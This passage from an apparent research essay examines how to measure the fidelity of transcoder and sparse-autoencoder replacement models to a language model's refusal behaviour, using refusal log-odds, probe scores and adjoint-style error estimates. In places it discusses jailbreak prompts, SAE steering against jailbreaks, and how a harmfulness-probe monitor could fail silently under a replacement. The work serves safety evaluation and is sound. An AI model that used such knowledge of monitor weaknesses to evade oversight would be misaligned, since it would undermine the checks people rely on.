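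A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of rates of change of each output with respect to each input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. The features that closely copy a neuron accounted for nearly all of this similarity. The other features, which make up most of the dictionary, reached only about 0.05 on their own. A transcoder can therefore reproduce a layer's output fairly well while responding differently to small changes in the input.

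*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) tests safety more directly, using SAE features to steer a model away from complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training. Across 13 SAEs at the same layer, neither FVU nor sparsity consistently predicted how well steering balanced safety against usefulness, though according to the paper extremely poor reconstruction would probably still do harm. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* similarly suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about. Both studies concern how useful the features are, which is not quite the same as whether the reconstruction preserves refusal, but they give little reason to treat a better FVU as evidence about a particular behaviour.

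### Writing a behaviour as a number

An adjoint-style estimator needs a quantity of interest that is a single number and changes smoothly with the activations. For refusal, an obvious choice is to compare the scores of tokens that usually begin a refusal with those of tokens that usually begin a compliant answer. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, use

$$J = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal R} e^{z_r} \; - \; \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal C} e^{z_c},$$

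where $z$ is the list of logits, $\mathcal R$ the set of refusal tokens and $\mathcal C$ the set of compliance tokens. A positive value favours refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses an earlier version in which $\mathcal C$ contains every token outside $\mathcal R$. That makes $J$ the log-odds that the next token is a refusal token.

The tolerance should depend on how close the original model is to changing its decision. If the log-odds of a refusal token are 5 in the original and 3 in the replacement, the error is 2 and the token's probability falls only from 99.3% to 95.3%. If the log-odds are 1 and −1, the error is still 2, but the probability falls from 73% to 27%.

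This quantity depends on the choice of tokens. For example, "I" can begin both "I can't help with that" and "I can help with that". In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) used a different proxy, the log-probability that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct would answer with the words "I can't". They predicted it from SAE features and looked for the cut-off that best separated refusals from other answers. On one set of harmful prompts, the best cut-off was about −28, a probability below one in a trillion. They explain that the log-probability is low even for prompts the model refuses, presumably because the model often words its refusals differently.

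The position at which $J$ is measured also matters. Weng and colleagues tracked how much the MLPs added to $J$ for harmful prompts compared with harmless ones in six models that reason before answering. The contribution was weak throughout the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.76 at the start of the answer. A researcher who measured $J$ halfway through the reasoning would miss most of this contribution.

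Even at the right position, $J$ covers only the first token of the answer. A model can open with an apology and then give the dangerous instructions. Having another language model judge the full answer, as Habibi and colleagues did, would catch this, but a yes-or-no verdict on generated text has no useful gradient. One compromise is to estimate the error in the log-odds and check separately how well the log-odds predict the judged answers.

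A second candidate is the score of a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from the model's activations. A linear probe's score is $J = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples. This score already has the form of the linear readouts used earlier, with $g = w$, so it has no linearisation error at the layer the probe reads.

A probe shows what information is present, but the model may not use it. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with versions that had been trained further, including to refuse. Probes could already detect harmful requests in the base models, and the further training didn't systematically improve them. But the MLPs' contribution to refusal on harmful prompts increased in all 18 pairs. A replacement model could therefore preserve a harmfulness probe's score and still lose the computation that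 leads from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the probe fixed. Training a new probe on the reconstructed activations shows whether they still contain the information, while keeping the old one shows whether an existing monitor would still work. AUROC, the usual score for a probe, can miss a failure of the existing monitor. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so adding 5 to every score leaves it unchanged. But a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed threshold would then raise many false alarms.

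When the claim is about a mechanism, the quantity can be the change in an output after an *intervention*, such as adding a vector to the activations or removing a feature:

$$J = y(\text{with the change}) - y(\text{without it}),$$

where $y$ could be the refusal log-odds. The researcher applies the same change to both models and compares the two values of $J$. This is especially useful for the *local* replacement model that researchers build for a single prompt. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains, that model adds each transcoder's error back in, so it behaves identically to the original on that prompt. The match is true by construction and is no evidence that the features are right, whereas the two models can still respond differently to an intervention.

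Testing features only by removing them can miss effects that adding them would reveal. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a small artificial network whose true features were known. Even in a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 features that seemed to match a true feature never became active when that feature was present, and in a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 never did. Removing these inactive features had no effect. But in five pairs of features that pointed in opposite directions, adding the matching SAE direction still steered the output strongly.

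Removal can also make a feature look too important. In SAEs dominated by one direction, several features may rebuild that direction together while their other components cancel out. Removing one of these features breaks the cancellation and damages the output. *Massive Activations* found that, on average, 47 of the 50 features with the largest removal effects had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start. In GPT-2, when it replaced a feature's value with another from the feature's normal active range instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match. A claim based on interventions should therefore specify what was changed, by how much and to what value.

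### Choosing the inputs as well as the output

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) averages error over both directions and inputs, and choosing a quantity of interest removes only the average over directions. If a replacement model gets the refusal log-odds exactly right on 999 prompts and is wrong by 10 on one more, its mean error is 0.01, but its worst error is 10, and an attacker would look for the prompt that produces it.

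A 2025 experiment at Google DeepMind shows that the error in a single chosen output can depend heavily on the inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained linear probes to detect harmful intent, using either a model's original activations or an SAE's reconstruction of them. Using the reconstruction lowered the AUROC by 0.0018 on new prompts of the same kinds as the training data, but by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on prompts from other datasets, including some with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data reduced the loss on the other datasets only to 0.039. The probe on the original activations remained almost perfect on both sets, so the reconstruction had lost information that the original activations contained.

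The larger figure is still an average over 3,850 examples, so the error on the worst prompt could be much greater. Bounding that error is a separate problem from choosing which output to measure, and it is usually much harder.

A fidelity claim's *operating domain* is the set of inputs it covers. A usable claim might be: "On each of these 500 jailbreak prompts, the replacement's refusal log-odds just before the first answer token are within 1 of the original's." This specifies the output, the position, the operating domain and the tolerance, and "each" makes it a claim about the worst case. Running both models on all 500 prompts would check it. A claim about every jailbreak of the same type would need a further argument.

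### Objections to targeting one output

*The dangerous behaviour may not be known in advance.* Much of the appeal of SAEs is that they can reveal something nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues noticed a feature that responded to question marks and realised only their harmless prompts contained questions, so their probes could have learned to detect punctuation instead of harm. Researchers disagree about how much of interpretability's value lies in such discoveries. In a discussion of this work, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, guessed about 35% and thought others might say close to 100%.

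However, exploration doesn't require a fidelity claim. After finding the question marks, the team could check the dataset. A researcher can explore with a general-purpose SAE and choose a quantity of interest only after finding a behaviour worth making a claim about. Someone worried about several behaviours can target several outputs. The objection still partly stands, because a replacement might discard the one feature that would have revealed the danger. No targeted score would show that loss, and a good FVU wouldn't rule it out.

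*A small norm protects every readout at once.* For an error vector $e$,

$$\max_{\|g\| = 1} |g \cdot e| = \|e\|.$$

This is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from earlier, and the readout $g = e/\|e\|$ reaches it. If $\|e\|$ is small enough on a given input, every unit readout is accurate on that input, including those nobody has thought of, which is an advantage over a targeted score.

In practice the norm is rarely small enough. For a randomly chosen unit readout in $d$ dimensions, the typical error is $\|e\|/\sqrt d$. Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, so the norm is about fifty times the typical error. If we require a norm small enough for the worst readout, we could reject a replacement that is accurate on the output of interest. FVU also gives a weaker guarantee than the norm, because it averages over inputs and is relative to the total variance.

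A high FVU is still a useful warning. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) steers image classifiers with SAE features. On a set of bird photographs where the FVU was about 1.93, which is worse than always predicting the mean, steering reduced accuracy by up to 5.84%. Steering only when the FVU was low avoided most of the harm and kept most of the gains elsewhere.

*KL divergence may be enough.* It measures error in the model's predictions, so it accounts for how the later layers use each direction. On a single prompt, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in the probability of any set of tokens, including refusals, to at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$.

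This limit is too loose for rare events. Suppose the original model begins a dangerous answer once in a thousand attempts and the replacement does so once in a million, while the relative frequencies of the other answers stay the same. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, even though the replacement understates the probability of a dangerous answer by a factor of a thousand. The error in the log-odds is about 6.9, large enough to make the discrepancy obvious.

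Averaging KL divergence over ordinary text can also miss errors on a specific task. When Deshpande inserted the paired SAEs into GPT-2, the ones trained to preserve readouts gave a KL divergence 1% to 2.6% lower on web text than their counterparts. But on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to, their accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower, and their error in the logit difference between the two names was larger.

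KL divergence can be a targeted quantity if the researcher measures it where the fidelity claim applies. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) computes it at the position its circuits are meant to explain, on prompts from the task under study. This is much better evidence than an average over web text. But the calculation uses only the top 100 logits, so it could miss a rare dangerous token. KL divergence also doesn't show whether a replacement model refuses too often or too rarely.

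A replacement model's output may match the original's for the wrong reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that two mechanisms that give the same output in every test count as equally faithful, even if one has parts that correspond to nothing in the original. A low reconstruction error doesn't rule this out, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild activations from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where those features were known.

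Given this objection, a match in refusal log-odds is evidence that the replacement predicts refusal on the tested prompts, but not that its features cause refusal in the original. To support the causal claim, the researcher should target the effect of an intervention, preferably several different ones. If removing a feature lowers the refusal log-odds by 4 in the replacement but by only 0.5 in the original, the explanation is wrong about that feature, even if the two models gave identical answers before the removal.

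## Building an adjoint-style estimator for a replacement model

Estimating the error in a chosen quantity $J$, such as the refusal log-odds, requires a residual for each layer of the replacement model and a weight for each residual. Standard neural-network software can compute both. Nobody appears to have published this estimator for a language model, but each step of the derivation is standard.

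### Two ways to split the error

Number the original network's layers from 1 to $L$ and write

$$h_{l+1} = F_l(h_l),$$

where $h_1$ is the input. In a transformer, the state $h_l$ is the residual stream at every token position, and $F_l$ contains the layer's attention, its MLP and the step that adds their results to the stream. The replacement model starts from the same input but has its own layers $G_l$, so it produces its own states, $\hat h_{l+1} = G_l(\hat h_l)$. The output error is $E = J(h_{L+1}) - J(\hat h_{L+1})$.

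Let $e_l = h_l - \hat h_l$ be the difference between the two states. Adding and subtracting $F_l(\hat h_l)$ gives

$$e_{l+1} = \big[F_l(h_l) - F_l(\hat h_l)\big] + r_l, \qquad r_l = F_l(\hat h_l) - G_l(\hat h_l).$$

The residual $r_l$ is the new error made in layer $l$, measured at the replacement's own state. The bracket is the error inherited from earlier layers. If $F_l$ is smooth, the bracket equals $\bar F_l \, e_l$, where $\bar F_l$ is the layer's Jacobian averaged along the straight line from $\hat h_l$ to $h_l$. Working back from the last layer gives an exact identity:

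$$E = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \bar z_{l+1} \cdot r_l, \qquad \bar z_l = \bar F_l^{\mathsf T} \bar z_{l+1},$$

where $\bar z_{L+1}$ is the gradient of $J$ averaged in the same way. In the matrix notation used for simulations, $A$ would have identity matrices on its diagonal and the negated Jacobians just below it. Solving $A^{\mathsf T} z = g$ then means substituting backwards from the last layer, which is backpropagation.

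Computing the averaged Jacobians requires both sets of states. A program that has run only the replacement can use the original layers' Jacobians at $\hat h_l$ instead. The result is the *replacement-state estimate*:

$$\eta_{\text{rep}} = \sum_l z_{l+1} \cdot r_l, \qquad z_l = F_l'(\hat h_l)^{\mathsf T} z_{l+1}, \qquad z_{L+1} = \nabla J(\hat h_{L+1}).$$

Adding and subtracting $G_l(h_l)$ instead gives another identity, in which the new error is measured at the original's state and the replacement's layers carry the inherited error forward:

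$$e_{l+1} = d_l + \big[G_l(h_l) - G_l(\hat h_l)\big], \qquad d_l = F_l(h_l) - G_l(h_l).$$

With the replacement's Jacobians taken at $h_l$, this becomes the *original-state estimate*:

$$\eta_{\text{orig}} = \sum_l w_{l+1} \cdot d_l, \qquad w_l = G_l'(h_l)^{\mathsf T} w_{l+1}, \qquad w_{L+1} = \nabla J(h_{L+1}).$$

For smooth layers, both estimates leave out only terms that are quadratic or higher in the differences between the states.

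The closest published method is in *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev, 2026). They treat a network's depth as continuous time, so that its states follow a differential equation and a real network with separate layers is a coarse approximation to it. Their estimate of the error in the training objective adds up three weighted residuals at each layer, for the states, the adjoint solution and the network's parameters. They neglect a higher-order remainder in practice. They use the estimate to decide where to add layers. In a replacement model, the parameters are already fixed and the error comes from substituting a different layer, so the parameter residual isn't needed.

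### A two-layer example

Suppose both layers of the original model square their input, and the input is 1. All three of the original's states are then 1. Suppose the replacement's first layer returns 1.1 for this input and its second layer is $G_2(h) = 2h - 1$, so the replacement's output is 1.2. If $J$ is the output itself, the true error is $1 - 1.2 = -0.20$.

| Calculation | Layer 1: residual × weight | Layer 2: residual × weight | Sum |
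|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement-state estimate | −0.1 × 2.2 | 0.01 × 1 | −0.21 |
| The same with the averaged slope | −0.1 × 2.1 | 0.01 × 1 | −0.20 |
| Original-state estimate | −0.1 × 2 | 0 × 1 | −0.20 |

In the replacement-state estimate, the weight 2.2 is the slope of the squaring function at 1.1. At the original's state the slope is 2, and using the average of the two slopes, 2.1, makes the sum exact. The original-state estimate is exact without averaging because $G_2$ is a straight line.

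The two exact sums divide the error differently. The second layer contributes 0.01 in one and nothing in the other, because $G_2$ matches squaring at 1 but not at 1.1. Attributing an amount of error to a layer therefore requires specifying the states at which the residuals were measured.

Each estimate combines residuals measured at one model's states with gradients through the other model. Other combinations can fail badly. For example, suppose $G_2$ always returns 1, so the replacement's output is 1 and the true error is zero. The replacement-state estimate is $-0.1 \times 2.2 + 0.21 = -0.01$, and the original-state estimate is zero. But multiplying the residuals at the original's states by the original's gradients gives $-0.1 \times 2 = -0.20$.

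This last combination is easy to compute because an ordinary run of the original model provides the gradients, and transcoder training already computes the residuals. It estimates how much the output would change if only one layer were replaced. In this example, replacing only the first layer gives an output of 1.21, an error of −0.21, which is close to the estimate of −0.20. The estimate is unreliable when several layers are replaced together, since a later replacement layer may respond to the earlier errors quite differently than the original layer would. The poor match between Jacobians in the Gemma layer described earlier suggests that this can matter in practice.

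### Computing the estimates in a transformer

When a transcoder replaces only the MLP, $F_l$ and $G_l$ have the same attention sublayer. Given the same input, they also compute the same attention output, which cancels in the residual. A program can compute the replacement-state estimate as follows:

1. Run the replacement model on the prompt. At each layer, give the original MLP the same input as the transcoder and store the difference between their outputs, $r_l = m_l - t_l$, where $m_l$ is the MLP's output and $t_l$ the transcoder's.
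2. Pass on $m_l + \text{stop}(t_l - m_l)$, where "stop" tells the software to treat a term as a constant when it computes gradients. The value is the transcoder's output, but the gradient is the MLP's.
3. Compute $J$ and run one backward pass to get its gradient with respect to every MLP output.
4. At each layer and token, take the dot product of the gradient and the residual. Add the results to get the total.

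For the original-state estimate, the program runs the original model, gives each transcoder the original MLP's input, and passes on $t_l + \text{stop}(m_l - t_l)$. This expression equals the MLP's output but has the transcoder's gradient. Both versions also work with cross-layer transcoders if $t_l$ is everything the features write to layer $l$'s MLP output, including what features in earlier layers write.

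| Task, for one prompt | Forward computation | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the total error exactly | Original once, replacement once | 0 |
| Replacement-state estimate | Replacement once, each original MLP once | 1 |
| Original-state estimate | Original once, each transcoder once | 1 |
| Split the error exactly among $L$ layers | Replacement once, original about $L/2$ times | 0 |
| Build an attribution graph | Original once, each transcoder once | One per target node |

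The exact split comes from running the replacement up to some layer and the original from there on. In the two-layer example, the output is 1 when the original runs from the start, 1.21 when it takes over after the first layer, and 1.2 when the replacement runs throughout. Subtracting each output from the one before it gives the two layers' contributions, −0.21 and 0.01. Splitting the error among tokens as well takes far more runs. With 20 layers and 100 tokens, computing all 2,000 contributions exactly would require about 1,000 forward passes, whereas all 2,000 can be estimated after one backward pass. A backward pass that skips parameter gradients takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass.

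Measuring the total error exactly takes less work than estimating it. An engineering surrogate is usually much quicker to run than the detailed model, but a replacement model may not be. In their work on *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for studying replacement models, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model itself. The transcoders used in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* for the language model Qwen-3 8B have 163,840 features per layer, while the model's states have 4,096 dimensions.

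### What attribution graphs already contain

An *attribution graph* shows how a replacement model computes its output on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the outputs and the *error nodes*. Each error node is $d_l$ at one token, the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The graph describes the local replacement model, which includes these errors as constants.

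The strength of the edge from a feature $s$ to a later node $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the feature's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which $t$'s input changes with it. For an error node, the edge is

$$d^{\mathsf T} J^{\blacktriangledown} v_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$, which Ameisen and colleagues call a backward Jacobian, gives the rate at which the residual stream at $t$ changes with the residual stream at the error node. To compute it, the program runs a backward pass from $t$ and treats all MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants. Only direct effects remain, and one backward pass gives every edge into $t$. Finding the effects of $n$ features by removing them one at a time would take about $n$ forward passes, as Hanna and colleagues point out.

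A full graph requires one backward pass per target feature. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the targets to the 7,500 most influential features and reports times from seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports about four minutes per graph for an 8-billion-parameter model. The original-state estimate needs only one backward pass because it doesn't separate direct effects from indirect ones. The gradient passes through the features and adds up the effects along all routes from an error node to $J$.

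Existing tools can already target something other than a single token's score. Hanna and colleagues' library accepts any function of the logits, such as the difference between two of them, and the documentation for a later version on PyPI, *circuit-tracer*, also lists custom directions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list graphs for probe scores among the open questions in a joint report by several AI companies and research groups.

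We can connect the graph with the estimate by multiplying every error term by the same number $s$ and rerunning the model, recomputing the attention. At $s = 1$ the output is the original model's, and at $s = 0$ it is the replacement's. The original-state estimate uses the output's slope at $s = 1$ as if it were constant down to $s = 0$.

An attribution graph doesn't give this slope directly, for two reasons. The first is that it freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors. Suppose an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to a token whose value is 10, so the token contributes 5. If an error in an earlier MLP raises the weight to 0.6, the contribution rises to 6, but the graph attributes none of that change to the error. Ameisen and colleagues give an example where freezing attention leaves out much of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt"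 again, the model attends to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt" before. The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it.

An estimator for the full replacement, which recomputes its attention as it runs, must therefore also let gradients pass through the attention patterns and normalisation. Each feature's input then no longer splits into an exact sum of edges. Some newer replacement models also replace attention with sparse, interpretable units. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention (OpenMOSS)*, a public website can now produce graphs from such a model for Qwen3-1.7B. An estimator for this kind of replacement would need a residual for each attention layer too.

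The other obstacle is that a graph normally contains only active features. Removing the error terms might switch some inactive features on and some active ones off. Many transcoders use the JumpReLU activation function, which returns zero below a threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. With a threshold of 1, if a feature's input falls from 1.05 to 0.95, its activation falls by 1.05, while the gradient predicts a fall of 0.1. The averaged-Jacobian identity doesn't cover such jumps, although switching between the models layer by layer still gives an exact split.

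### Why graph scores are not error estimates

Researchers summarise how much of a graph comes from error nodes with two scores. Both start from the matrix of edge strengths. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the result $A$. The strength of a longer path is the product of its edges, and the total over all paths is the *influence matrix*:

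$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

The *replacement score* is the share of the total influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens instead of from error nodes. The *completeness score* is the average share of each node's direct inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the completeness score gives partial credit to a path that starts from an error node but later passes through features. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes versions used on the Neuronpedia website, which credit only the features a user has placed in labelled groups.

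Take a graph with one feature. It receives 4 from the prompt and 4 from an error node, so its activation is 8. The output receives 8 from the feature and −2 from a second error node, for a total of 6. After rescaling, the feature provides 0.8 of the output's input, and half of the feature's own input comes from the prompt. The replacement score is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The completeness score is

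$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.8} \approx 0.67.$$

Without the error nodes, the feature's activation and the output both fall to 4, assuming the feature stays active, so the output error is $6 - 4 = 2$. The signed contributions of the two error nodes, 4 and −2, also sum to 2. If the second error node contributed +2 instead, the output would be 10 and the error would be 6, but both scores would stay the same because they ignore signs. They would also stay the same if every number in the graph, and therefore the error, were ten times larger.

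We can therefore use the scores to compare how much of each graph is interpretable, but not to estimate an output error. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a completeness score of about 0.95 for its replacements of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but this doesn't mean the replacements' outputs are within 5% of the original models' outputs.

Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders together to make the replacement's predictions closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, while the fraction of variance unexplained barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. The replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means that a larger share of the influence came from error nodes even though the predictions had become more accurate.

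The signed calculation can also be applied to a simplified graph. Full graphs are too large for a person to inspect, so researchers remove the less influential nodes. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70, while a milder setting kept 236 nodes and gave a score of 0.87. When Lindsey and colleagues remove a feature, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and token. Weighting these enlarged error nodes by their signed effect on $J$ would estimate how much of the output the simplified graph leaves out.

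### How closely replacement models have matched the original

Ameisen and colleagues' 2025 evaluation illustrates how large the errors can be. Their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but as mentioned earlier, the replacement matched the original's next token on only 50% of test prompts. They trained the transcoder on the original's states, whereas a running replacement works from its own states, which already contain errors from earlier layers.

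The agreement rate depends heavily on the prompts. The 50% figure comes from varied text, excluding the easiest predictions. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* reports 97% to 99% agreement for Qwen-3 replacements on prompts with a fixed format, such as choosing among four memory operations. The models and transcoders also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. But it shows that a single agreement rate is a poor guide to agreement on new inputs.

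Whether a replacement model is adequate also depends on which part of the output matters. *DifFRACT* replaced all 32 MLPs in an image-generating model without adding any error terms. The new images kept the overall composition and the positions of objects but differed in textures, small objects and sharp edges. This replacement could therefore be adequate for a claim about where the model places objects but inadequate for one about fine detail.

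Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the local replacement model responds to changes as the original does. With attention patterns fixed in both models, they altered the activations at one token, for instance by changing an earlier feature, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies compounded with each further layer. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, and larger dictionaries did worse. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation factors are partly responsible, since the original model would recompute them after each change.

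Other tests gave more encouraging results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Many interventions on groups of features also had the expected effects. But these mostly checked the direction of an effect, and the team usually reported the layer range where the effect was largest. Such a test can succeed even if the replacement model gets the size of the effect badly wrong.

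This mismatch doesn't invalidate the original-state estimate. The estimate concerns the difference between the two models' outputs, and the replacement's gradients are the right ones for calculating how errors propagate through the replacement. But the calculation shows only how errors reach the output in the replacement, and they may take different routes in the original.

### What least-squares training does to the residuals

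A finite element solution has a residual that is zero for every test function on its mesh. Transcoders have a similar property, but only on average over their training data. Suppose a transcoder predicts $\hat y(x) = W a(x) + b$, where $a(x)$ lists the feature activations for input $x$, $W$ holds the decoder weights and $b$ is a constant vector, called the decoder bias. Training minimises the average of $\|y(x) - \hat y(x)\|^2$ plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse. If the penalty doesn't depend on $b$, the derivative with respect to $b$ is zero at a minimum only if

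$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y(x) - \hat y(x)\,\big] = 0,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training data. For any fixed readout $g$, the average of $g \cdot (y - \hat y)$ is then zero as well.

The average signed error in a fixed readout does not measure the size of individual errors. A transcoder that is 10 too high on half of its inputs and 10 too low on the other half has an average signed error of zero. A small average signed error is therefore not evidence of fidelity. The average absolute or squared error would show that the individual errors are large.

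The average signed error can also be zero over all inputs but nonzero over the ones that matter. Suppose the error in a refusal readout is 0.1 on the 99% of prompts that are ordinary and −9.9 on the 1% that are jailbreaks. The overall average is $0.099 - 0.099 = 0$, even though the error on jailbreaks is large. The average is informative when it is taken only over the fidelity claim's operating domain.

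There is a closer counterpart to Galerkin orthogonality if training also leaves the decoder weights free of any penalty or constraint. The derivative with respect to the weights of feature $i$ is then zero only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,a_i(x)\,(y(x) - \hat y(x))\,\big] = 0.$$

The feature activations now play the role of the test functions. If the adjoint weights were constants plus fixed combinations of the feature activations, the average estimate would be zero, just as an adjoint solution from the same mesh gives an estimate of zero. But a transcoder's residual cancels only across many inputs, not within a single problem as a finite element residual does, so the estimate for one prompt can still be far from zero.

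These results require a squared-error loss, a decoder bias that training can adjust freely, and training that has reached a point where the derivatives of the loss are zero. They hold for inputs from the training distribution, when the transcoders read the original model's states. In a running replacement, the later transcoders receive different inputs, so their average residuals need not be zero. Ameisen and colleagues' formula for their cross-layer transcoder has no decoder bias, and their sparsity penalty includes the decoder weights, so neither condition is guaranteed for it.

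The readout also has to be the same for every input. In a deep network, the adjoint weights usually change from prompt to prompt, and they may be correlated with the residuals. If the residual is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, a constant weight of 2 gives contributions of 2 and −2, which average to zero. But weights of 3 and 1 give contributions of 3 and −1, which average to 1. Replacing a layer can therefore shift the average output even when the layer's average residual is zero.

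### What an estimate adds to a direct comparison

Because a direct comparison already gives the total error on a prompt, an estimator is useful only for other tasks.

The estimator splits the total estimated error by layer and token. This would help with an example from Ameisen and colleagues, in which a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to write malware but disguises the request with scrambled spelling and capitals. The model refuses. In the attribution graph, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An estimate with the refusal log-odds as $J$ would show which of these errors the refusal depends on and in which direction, though not what the errors mean. A researcher could then restore the original MLPs at those places or train better transcoders for them.

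The exact total also lets us compute the effectivity index for every prompt, a check that engineers rarely have. In the two-layer example, the index is 1.05 for the replacement-state estimate. An index far from 1 is a sign that the split by layer is unreliable, but an index near 1 is weaker evidence that the split is reliable, because mistakes in the individual contributions may cancel.

**Screening interventions.** A claim about mechanisms may involve thousands of possible interventions. With 5,000 active features, removing each one separately in both models would take 10,000 forward passes. Gradients can predict the results much more quickly. For a per-layer transcoder, removing a feature with activation $a$ and decoder vector $v$ changes the MLP's output by $-av$. Let $z$ and $w$ be the gradients of $J$ with respect to that output through the original and the local replacement, both computed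 at the original's states. The predicted difference between the effects in the two models is

$$-a\,(z - w) \cdot v.$$

One forward pass through the original and its transcoders, followed by two backward passes, gives this number for every feature. Running the 50 interventions with the largest predicted differences in both models would take another 100 forward passes. The transcoder errors $d_l$ don't appear in the formula, so a local replacement can match the original's output perfectly and still respond wrongly to an intervention. In the example where $G_2$ always returns 1, the second layer has no error at the original's state, but raising the first layer's output by 0.1 changes the original's output by 0.21 and doesn't change the replacement's. The gradients predict a difference of 0.2.

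Screening this way can miss interventions whose effects are far from linear, because a gradient describes only small changes. Ameisen and colleagues often had to make large changes, setting features to negative multiples of their normal values, to change the model's answer. A sample of the interventions with small predicted differences should therefore be run as well.

The adjoint weights show which directions in each layer's residual affect the total error on a prompt, so training can penalise the residual more in those directions than in others.

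**Supporting bounds.** Running both models on a prompt measures the output error only for that prompt. The layered identity can help bound the error on untested prompts, because it expresses the error in terms of residuals and sensitivities. If both can be proven to stay within bounds over a whole set of inputs, the identity gives a bound on the output error for every input in the set.

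## How accurate first-order estimates are inside neural networks

An adjoint-style estimate uses gradients to predict the effect of transcoder errors. Such predictions are exact only for very small changes, and transcoder errors may be large. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works for transcoder errors, but researchers have tested attribution patching, a closely related calculation, with mixed results.

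### Patching an activation and predicting the result

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another and measures how much the output changes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer. To test one attention head, a researcher runs the model on the changed prompt but overwrites the head's output with its value from the original prompt. If the logit of "Mary" then rises relative to that of "John", the head carries information about who should receive the bag.

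Every patch needs its own forward pass, and there may be far too many to run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter model. *Attribution patching* predicts all the results at once. Let $a$ be a component's activation in one run and $a + \delta$ its activation in the other, and let $M$ be the output as a function of that activation. Then

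$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

Two forward passes give $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient.

Now let $a$ be an MLP's output and $a + \delta$ its transcoder's output on the same input. Activation patching replaces that one MLP and measures the change in $J$. Attribution patching predicts the change by multiplying $\delta$ by a gradient. This is the dual-weighted residual estimate for a single replaced layer with the sign reversed, because the error there is the original output minus the replacement's. The original-state estimate takes the gradient at the MLP's output, and the replacement-state estimate takes it at the transcoder's.

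In the earlier two-layer example, replacing only the first layer changes that layer's output from 1 to 1.1 and the final output from 1 to 1.21. The gradient at 1 gives an estimated change of 0.20, and the gradient at 1.1 gives 0.22. The true change is 0.21.

### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, split the true change using a Taylor expansion:

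$$\Delta = \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\, \delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \Phi.$$

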